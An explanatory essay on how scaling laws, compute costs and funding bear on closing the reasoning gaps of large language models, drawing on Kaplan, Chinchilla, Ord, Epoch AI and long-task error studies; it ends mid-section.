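# Does closing the reasoning gaps of large language models take exponentially growing investment, and how does funding set the timeline?

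## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Since about 2019, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, which takes more computing power and therefore more money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by over 100 experts, estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. That growth has come with exponential investment, meaning spending that multiplies by a roughly constant factor each year instead of rising by a constant amount.

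A reasoning gap is a kind of problem that people solve reliably and the language models of a given date do not. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that models still fail at counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. The definition includes a date because gaps close, sometimes within months. Closing the remaining gaps may require exponentially growing budgets, or such budgets may only be how the industry has closed gaps so far. How far funding controls the timeline depends on which of these is true.

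### What the money buys

Funding pays for compute, the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Researchers write large totals in powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. These operations run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Spending on chips and their data centres is capital expenditure, because these assets last for years.

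Most training compute has usually gone into pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous quantity of text and at each point predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss measures the model's prediction error, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss cannot fall to zero because some text, such as a stranger's telephone number, can't be predicted from the words before it, however much the model has read. The error that would remain with unlimited compute and data is the irreducible loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss or another measure of performance to compute, model size or data.

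Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, a checker judges the result, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a right answer. In mathematics and programming, the checker can be another program, so developers can run millions of attempts without paying people to mark them.

Inference compute is the compute a model uses each time someone runs it. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every token in that chain requires compute. Developers pay for training once per model, but they pay for inference at every use. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes the RL compute that teaches a model better reasoning techniques from the compute the model uses to apply them.

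The time horizon is one attempt to measure whether a model is useful, which none of the above does. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would take, not how long the model runs. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems of 2025 had a horizon of about 30 minutes on software tasks at an 80% success rate, and that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous six years.

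Besides money, these numbers depend on algorithmic progress, meaning new methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Ord used estimates that each year physical compute was growing fourfold and better methods were cutting the compute needed by a factor of three, so that effective compute grew about twelvefold.

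### From GPT-2 to GPT-6

OpenAI's GPT models show the pattern most clearly. By Ord's figures, GPT-2 (2019) took 4e21 FLOP to train, GPT-3 (2020) took 3e23 and GPT-4 (2023) took 2e25. Each model took about 70 times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much as GPT-2. Users noticed a clear improvement each time, but Ord objects that one would hope to notice some improvement after using 70 times as much compute.

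Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put the pretraining GPT-5 would have needed to stay on trend at 1e27 FLOP, but GPT-5 did not stay on trend. Around September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, developers learned to get far more out of the training that follows pretraining. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a developer could now spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training to match a model that had $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. These figures are rounded and based on little data, but the savings are why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on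 many useful tasks.

Epoch AI counted only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, was still on course to rise that year. Epoch also guessed that GPT-6 would return to a larger training run, which looks right. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI describes the September 2026 model as the product of its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But the number of GPUs alone doesn't determine how many FLOP the run used, so we can't tell from it whether Astra was another 70-fold increase.

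### What a straight line can hide

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart in which the model's score on a mathematics contest rose in a straight line as compute increased. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute by the same factor rather than adding the same amount. The table shows the effect with invented numbers, for a test on which every ten points require ten times as much compute as the ten before.

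| Test score | Compute (units) | Place on a logarithmic axis | Place on an ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 cm | 1 mm |
| 40% | 10 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 50% | 100 | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| 60% | 1,000 | 3 cm | 1 m |
| 70% | 10,000 | 4 cm | 10 m |

On the logarithmic axis, the five points form a line that fits on a postcard. On a linear axis, the last point is ten metres away, and the final ten points of score account for nine-tenths of that distance.

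Most readers know logarithmic scales from charts like the one for Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line understates exponential growth. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line makes the result look better than it is, as Ord points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Ord compares OpenAI's chart for o1 with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which researchers ran models on the same problem up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. This brute-force method gives much the same straight line between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the chart cannot show this, partly because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis.

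He also says that better evidence would be a steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score. Either would be a deeper improvement than a method that makes everything three times cheaper. Such a method shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope, so the next ten points still cost ten times as much as the last ten.

### Three meanings of "exponential"

People use the word for at least three different relations, and arguments about AI spending often slide between them.

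Spending can grow exponentially *over time*. If a company spends S₀ now and multiplies its budget by g each year, after t years it spends S₀ × gᵗ. Companies choose to increase their budgets this way and could stop doing so.

Cost can grow exponentially *with capability*. If each unit of improvement multiplies the compute bill by k, a bill that starts at C₀ reaches C₀ × kⁿ after n units. In the table above, k = 10. This relation describes the technology and would hold even if spending stopped.

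Under a *power law*, cost rises as capability raised to some fixed power. If the power is 3, doubling capability always multiplies cost by 8, but each equal step in capability multiplies it by less than the step before. Going from 1 to 2 multiplies cost by 8, from 2 to 3 by about 3.4, and from 3 to 4 by about 2.4. A power law is not exponential, and computer scientists usually count it as the tractable case. The difficulty is the size of the power, which Ord reads as about 20 for prediction error and compute.

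Exponentially rising costs require exponentially growing spending only if improvements are to come at a steady pace. Suppose, generously, that each GPT generation up to GPT-4 brought an equal gain, and that the next gain also takes 70 times as much compute as the last. If compute grows fivefold a year, the next gain takes about 2.6 years. If compute doubles each year, it takes a little over six. If compute rises by a fixed amount each year, gains still come, but each takes 70 times as long as the last.

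### The argument as four premises

The claim that reasoning gaps will close only as fast as investors pay for it contains several separate claims:

1. With a fixed method, equal gains in capability need compute to multiply by a constant factor.
2. No cheaper route will close the remaining reasoning gaps.
3. The money for such growth will keep coming (or, in the pessimistic version, it will not).
4. Investors' expectations decide which routes developers try.

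People who agree on little else support Premise 1, but whether it holds depends largely on what counts as an equal gain. An equal gain could be ten points on a test, a fixed drop in loss or a doubling of the time horizon, and the growth in compute can look exponential by one of these measures and follow a power law by another. The qualifier "with a fixed method" also matters, because methods have changed.

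That makes premise 2 logically the weakest of the four. It is a claim about methods nobody has found yet, so no measurement of present methods can establish it. The reasoning techniques of 2024 are already a partial counterexample, because for some tasks they improved results as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have. But they have needed fast-growing compute of their own. Ord cites the human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text, as proof that a more efficient way of learning is possible, though this doesn't show that anyone will find one soon.

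Premise 3 concerns finance. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said even a slight miscalculation in spending could sink his company. If the first two premises hold and the money stops growing, progress slows. If premise 2 fails, a slowdown in funding hinders progress much less, and the date depends mainly on when somebody has the right idea.

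Premise 4 makes premise 2 harder to test. If backers pay only for larger versions of what already works, premise 2 can look true only because nobody has tested cheaper routes. Commercial pressure does affect technical decisions. For example, Epoch AI thinks competition from rival laboratories is a main reason OpenAI quickly trained a smaller GPT-5 instead of spending longer on a larger one.

### Who holds what

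Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued most confidently that scale suffices. In *Three Observations* (2025) he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". This logarithmic relationship is premise 1, though Altman presents it as good news. He was running a company that depends on such investment, which is a reason to look for other evidence but not to think him wrong. Amodei holds a similar view. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he stood by what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he has held since 2017. According to this hypothesis, progress depends on a few ingredients, chiefly compute, data, training time and an objective that scales.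 He argues that RL improves with scale just as pretraining did.

Others doubt that scaling language models will close the reasoning gaps, however much is spent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that it will not produce human-level AI, and has founded a company to build something else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His view is notable because his early work did much to show that scaling works. Still, Transformer's survey of these doubters, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and so far the doubt rests mainly on views about what intelligence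 is.

Ord accepts that scaling works but objects to its price, calling the scaling laws "proof of poor but predictable scaling". His strongest example is o3, the successor to o1, which reached 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. At its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would do the same work for $3. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that the data on how RL scales are too limited to support strong conclusions.

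Ord and Altman both accept that steady gains require resources to multiply, but they disagree about what those gains are worth. Altman claims that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for investment to stop growing soon. Ord accepts that returns might outgrow costs in this way, but he thinks this still has to be demonstrated. If they did, each model could earn the money for the next until power, chips or data ran short.

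## How much compute a lower prediction error costs

Premise 1 is easiest to test on pretraining, where each run has a single loss value. Researchers compute the loss by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, flipping the sign and averaging over the text. The unit is the nat. A model with a loss of 3 nats is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, because e³ is about 20. At 6 nats the number is about 400. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 is therefore a large improvement, and the best-known figure about scaling is the amount of compute needed for such a halving.

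### A million times the compute

That figure comes from work at OpenAI in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest had 768 parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and the largest 1.5 billion. The details of the design hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. What mattered was scale, and the loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of text and in compute. For compute C, with the split between size and text chosen well, they found

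L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a fitted constant. To halve L, compute must grow by a factor k for which k^0.05 = 2. That makes k equal to 2^20, or a little over a million. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and the 70-fold step between GPT generations lowers it by 19%.

A change of only 0.007 in the exponent changes the million-fold figure more than fivefold. The same paper gives an exponent of 0.057 for its runs before a correction for inefficient training settings, and 0.054 when it derives the exponent from other fits. Halving the error takes about 190,000 times the compute with 0.057 and about 375,000 times with 0.054.

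A bigger problem is that the loss predicted by the formula falls towards zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and estimated where the trend would have to break. Above roughly 9e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, their law for compute predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows. The loss at that point is about 1.7 nats, which they offered as a rough guess at the irreducible loss. GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.4 nats. So by 2023 the largest training runs had probably left the range in which this law could hold as written.

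### A law with a floor

Two years later a group at DeepMind put the floor into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the data. The sum of the two penalties, L − E, is the reducible loss, which is the only part of the loss that more spending can reduce.

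For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of just over 3. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran.

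The constants needed correcting, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading off each dot's position and colour. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20 and the original team's other two methods agreed with 20. The error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Members of the original team confirmed that the problems arose because their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 in the published text added to the error.

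| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss, nats) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β (training text) | 0.285 | 0.366 |

With the replication's constants, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 nats and its text penalty is 0.13, so it had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's penalties are nearly balanced at 0.08 and 0.075, and they add up to 0.16, compared with 0.18 for Gopher. By the same formula, a model with a well-chosen ratio of parameters to text could have matched Gopher with about half the compute.

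### The price of halving what can be halved

The law with a floor also gives a price for each improvement, and the derivation is short. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model means less text. At the best split, shifting a little compute from one to the other gains nothing, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both shrink as the same power of compute. Call that power γ. If A/N^α falls as C^−γ, then N must grow as C^(γ/α), and by the same reasoning D must grow as C^(γ/β). But N times D grows exactly as fast as C, so γ/α + γ/β = 1, which gives

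γ = αβ / (α + β)

With the replication's constants, γ is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or about 0.178. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178) times the compute, or about 49 times. The original constants give γ = 0.155 and a factor of about 88. As a check on the lower factor, halving the size penalty takes 7.3 times as many parameters, halving the text penalty takes 6.7 times as many tokens, and 7.3 × 6.7 is about 49.

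The 70-fold increase in compute between GPT generations takes about 2.6 years at the recent pace of growth and cuts the reducible loss roughly in half.

The next table applies both laws to the compute of the GPT models. The results are for hypothetical models that split this compute in the best way between model size and training text, not for the real GPTs. Because the two laws come from different collections of text, the numbers are comparable only within a column.

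| Compute (FLOP) | Loss by the 2020 law | Loss by the law with a floor | Reducible part of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e21 (GPT-2) | 2.19 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| 3e23 (GPT-3) | 1.77 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 2e25 (GPT-4) | 1.43 | 1.90 | 0.084 |
| 1.4e27 (70 times GPT-4) | 1.16 | 1.86 | 0.039 |

Under the 2020 law, total loss falls by about 19% at each step. If the loss has a floor, the total falls by 9%, then 5%, then 2%, although the part above the floor still falls by more than half each time.

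### Why one figure is a million and the other 49

Halving the total loss takes a million times as much compute under a formula with no floor. The figure of 49 times is for halving the distance between the loss and a floor of 1.8 nats. With that floor, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 2.2 nats, because 1.1 is below the floor.

The missing floor also distorted the 2020 exponent, as did the method of counting parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model, but they make up half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters, and many of the 2020 models were smaller than that. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models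 in the 2020 size range, counted parameters the 2020 way and fitted a formula without a floor. The resulting exponent was close to the one Kaplan and colleagues had reported. Pearce and Song found similar support when they trained five tiny models. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49 when they counted all parameters, and to the power 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. So the two studies mostly agree about how models behave, and fitting only small models that follow the Chinchilla law gives roughly the 2020 law.

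Later work favours the Chinchilla form, which includes a floor on the loss, over the 2020 form, but does not treat it as final. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits both forms to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, then tests how well they predict the loss at other ratios. The Chinchilla form explained 78% of the variation on average and the 2020 form 50%. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a newer formula that borrows from both, and in one comparison its error on larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla form's. Any single fit should still be treated with caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

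The height of the floor is the most important uncertainty here. It is 1.69 nats with the original constants and 1.82 with the replication's. That difference of 0.12 is larger than the reducible loss remaining at GPT-4's compute under the replication's formula, which is 0.084 nats. With the original constants, 0.13 nats would remain. Researchers can say fairly confidently that each halving of the reducible loss takes tens of times more compute, but they know much less about how much reducible loss is left.

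Because loss has a floor, whether premise 1 holds for loss depends on how equal gains are defined. If each gain is an equal percentage cut in the reducible loss, each multiplies the compute required by the same factor, as the premise claims. If each gain is a fixed number of nats, the compute required rises faster than exponentially. Going from 0.4 to 0.3 nats above the floor takes 5 times the compute, from 0.3 to 0.2 takes about 10 times, and from 0.2 to 0.1 takes 49 times.

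### Are these returns poor?

In his Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles accuracy. Under the 2020 scaling law, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the amount of text as the 11th and the model size as the 13th. By comparison, he says, computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in the problems they call tractable. He adds that this growth is hard to see on the famous charts because their axes are logarithmic and stretched so that the line runs from corner to corner.

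Ord then argues that the Chinchilla results point to a worse trend, in which the compute needed grows faster than any power of accuracy. A power law would be a straight line on logarithmic axes, but in the Chinchilla chart of loss against compute, the line through the best runs flattens out.

The arithmetic is right. With the replication's constants, the slope of the line means that the required compute grows as about the 32nd power of accuracy at GPT-2's compute and nearly the 130th at GPT-4's. But the line flattens for any curve with a floor. Accuracy in Ord's sense can't exceed one divided by E, or about 0.55, so the compute needed for each further step must go to infinity as accuracy approaches that ceiling. The line would flatten even for a far more efficient learner that halved its reducible loss with every doubling of compute. Kaplan and colleagues described a thought experiment in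 which a string of random tokens is appended to every text. This raises the loss by a constant that no model can remove, so the line bends, although the model has learned exactly as much about language as before. They suggested that the distance from the floor would be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant improvement in quality.

The irreducible loss seems to account for most of the bend. If it accounts for all of it, the distance from that floor should follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. Besiroglu and colleagues found that a formula of this kind fits their 240 runs closely, after excluding five others that used very little text for their model size. This test is weaker than it looks, because the same fit also chose the height of the floor that makes the line straight. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a second bend, which the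 floor can't explain. At high compute, the best model size grew more slowly than a power law, though under their formula it should have followed one exactly. So Ord may be partly right about the largest runs, but the flattening in the chart isn't good evidence for it.

Ord's broader complaint still holds in a milder form. Measured from the floor, compute grows as the 5.6th power of improvement with the replication's constants, or the 6.5th with the original ones. Both exponents are far below 20 but still about double what computer scientists are used to. Ord also explains why people like Sutskever and Amodei could be impressed by the same laws. In 2020, a large company could afford training runs thousands of times larger than any earlier experiment, and the laws gave reason to expect that the extra compute would work.

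### Whether the slope could change

Raising the exponents in these laws would steepen the slope, which would help more than a one-off saving in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that there is room to raise them and urge researchers to try. Theory for simple two-layer networks gives α = 0.5, and 0.5 is also the best that standard training methods could achieve for β. If both reached 0.5, γ would be 0.25 and each halving would take 16 times the compute instead of 49.

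More recent theory suggests that this will be hard, at least for models that learn from ordinary text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for training text from how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the measured exponents for two kinds of network on two small collections of text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on progressively simpler artificial text, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before, and found that the exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler.

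If the slope depends mostly on the text, a better network architecture trained on the same text will shift the curve without making it much steeper. Neither study shows this for frontier models, and the theory covers only the case where text is the bottleneck. Still, the theory suggests that a better slope is most likely to come from changes to the data or the training objective.

### What an exponentially growing budget buys over a fixed one

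A law with a floor has an odd consequence for competition. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on a training run every year. Both start with the same budget. Both also benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which multiply effective compute by 2.8. They use the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.155:

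L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The leader pulls ahead and then loses most of the lead. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 nats after a little over three years, when the leader is spending about $70,000 per run. After ten years the leader spends around $340 million per run and the other developer still spends $1,000, but the gap is down to 0.09 nats. After twenty years it is about 0.01. The gap shrinks because the leader is already close to the floor, while shared progress in hardware and algorithms keeps bringing the other developer closer to it. The gap hardly changes if growth in investment slows or stops after five years, so a funding freeze would barely reduce the leader's advantage if loss were all that mattered.

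The result depends heavily on how much progress is shared. If hardware stopped improving and leading developers kept their algorithms secret, the meek model would never improve, and the gap would widen until the leader reached the floor. The exponent matters less. With an exponent of 0.057, as in the 2020 work, the gap peaks after about ten years.

A gap of 0.09 nats isn't obviously small, either. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The observer would need about 13 tokens for a gap of 0.20 nats and about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two, for a gap of 0.09. Tiny differences per token add up over a long document. The observed record is also mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price per token, the best had been catching up with the best models overall, but among models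 of similar size, the gap looked constant or even growing.

The most important limit, stated in the paper's abstract, is that its analysis assumes a fixed next-token objective. All language models then learn to predict the same human text, so their prediction errors approach the same floor. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text change what a model learns, and the paper leaves open whether its result holds in those cases. It also mentions contests between opponents, where a slight edge can decide who wins, and the few tokens that involve elementary arithmetic. A model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens, yet they barely affect the average loss. The shrinking gap is therefore a strong argument about text prediction but a much weaker one about reasoning.

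### The supply of text

All these calculations assume that there is always more text to train on. Each halving of the reducible loss takes nearly seven times as many tokens, and spending more on chips does not increase the supply of human writing.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of training text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised their figures in 2024. They put the indexed web (the pages that search engines cover) at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of it is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. They also multiplied the supply by 3 to 5, because developers can train on the same text several times before the benefit runs out. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets of the time held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing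 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the whole stock would take about 5e28 FLOP, or 2,500 times as much as GPT-4. By the replication's constants, that is enough to halve the reducible loss twice more, from 0.084 nats to about 0.02. Beyond that point, extra compute could only go toward a larger model, and even an infinitely large one would remove only the loss due to limited model size, about half of what was left.

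Developers may reach the limit on available text sooner than the 20-to-1 rule implies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times has good reason to make it smaller, so that it is cheaper to run, and train it on much more text.

There are several ways around the limit. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all text online, including what search engines don't reach, comes to about 3,100 trillion tokens, although much of it is in private accounts or on closed platforms. Video might add the equivalent of another 1,350 trillion and images 300 trillion, if what models learn from them carries over to language. They also discuss text that models generate themselves, and methods that learn more from each token. Amodei told journalists in 2023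 that he saw a 10% chance of a data shortage stalling scaling. But the scaling laws above describe training on fresh human text, and their exponents may not hold for any of these substitutes.

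## From lower prediction error to better reasoning

Customers want language models that write correct proofs and working programs. A model's loss predicts this ability only loosely, because it averages prediction error over every token in a text, and most tokens involve no reasoning.

A small drop in average loss can come with a large gain in reasoning or with none. Suppose an argument depends on one token in every thousand, such as the result of a subtraction. If the model's probability for the correct token there rises from 50% to 90%, the loss on that token falls by 0.59 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0006 nats, less than 1% of the reducible loss remaining at GPT-4's compute. Slightly better predictions of commas could lower the average just as much without improving the model's reasoning.

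All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady improvement look sudden. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the example of multiplication. A model writes the answer one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. With a ten-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Lohn thinks many of the "emergent" abilities that researchers have reported, which seem to appear suddenly, come from this kind of scoring.

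### How small errors limit long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to argue that short tests understate progress. They assume that a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, that errors are independent of each other, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

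H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on single-step tests, but it lets the model complete chains ten times as long at the same success rate. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length. The last column matters to anyone who needs reliable results, because a model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 steps with 99% success.

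Each doubling of the chain's length still requires halving the error rate, and the formula doesn't show how much compute that takes. As a rough guess, errors per step might fall in proportion to the reducible loss. Each doubling would then require 49 times as much compute, which would take about 2.4 years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year. But Bengio and colleagues reported that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months. Either errors on the important steps fell much faster than the loss, or developers found other ways to lengthen the chain.

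Sinha and colleagues then tested execution on its own, with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

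All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

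Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on, partly because errors in the record of earlier turns made new errors more likely. When the researchers removed all errors from that record, models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect at turn 100. When they planted errors in it, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. Reasoning models trained with RL did not show this effect.

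Reasoning also helped when the researchers asked for many additions in a single turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. By the formula, GPT-5's accuracy per step is about 99.99% and Gemini's is about 99.8%, a difference that few single-step tests could detect. Sinha and colleagues call success at this task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

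### When errors are not independent

A model can complete a longer or shorter chain of steps than the formula predicts. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may notice a mistake and fix it. An agent that is 99% accurate per step and repairs nine of every ten errors gets as far as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none. But if early mistakes cause later ones, an agent completes fewer steps than its accuracy on the first steps suggests.

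Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found that models completed long chains of subtasks more often than expected. The researchers, who work at the software company Postman, gave 19 models jobs that require a series of requests to web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a meter reading. The models passed 93% of single subtasks. They finished 74% of chains of 20 subtasks, compared with the 41% expected if errors were independent. Both chain figures exclude two groups of tasks, which contained most of the tasks that no model could pass.

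Part of the difference comes from the grading. The grader checks the final subtask and the earlier results it depends on, so a model can make some mistakes without losing credit. The rest may be real, because a model that handles the early part of a job tends to handle the later part too.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite, that reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. It attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But if each step fails equally often on average, correlation alone should raise reliability, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. An error rate that rises during the run would explain the result better, and Sinha and colleagues observed such a rise.

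*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In the paper's mathematical model, success on long tasks depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs an error. Better checking could therefore let agents complete longer chains of steps even if accuracy per step stayed the same.

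### The size of problem a model can solve

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how success depends on problem size instead of assuming an error rate. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on four tasks. The models had to add n numbers, check whether n brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of n digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list of n. The size n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each size.

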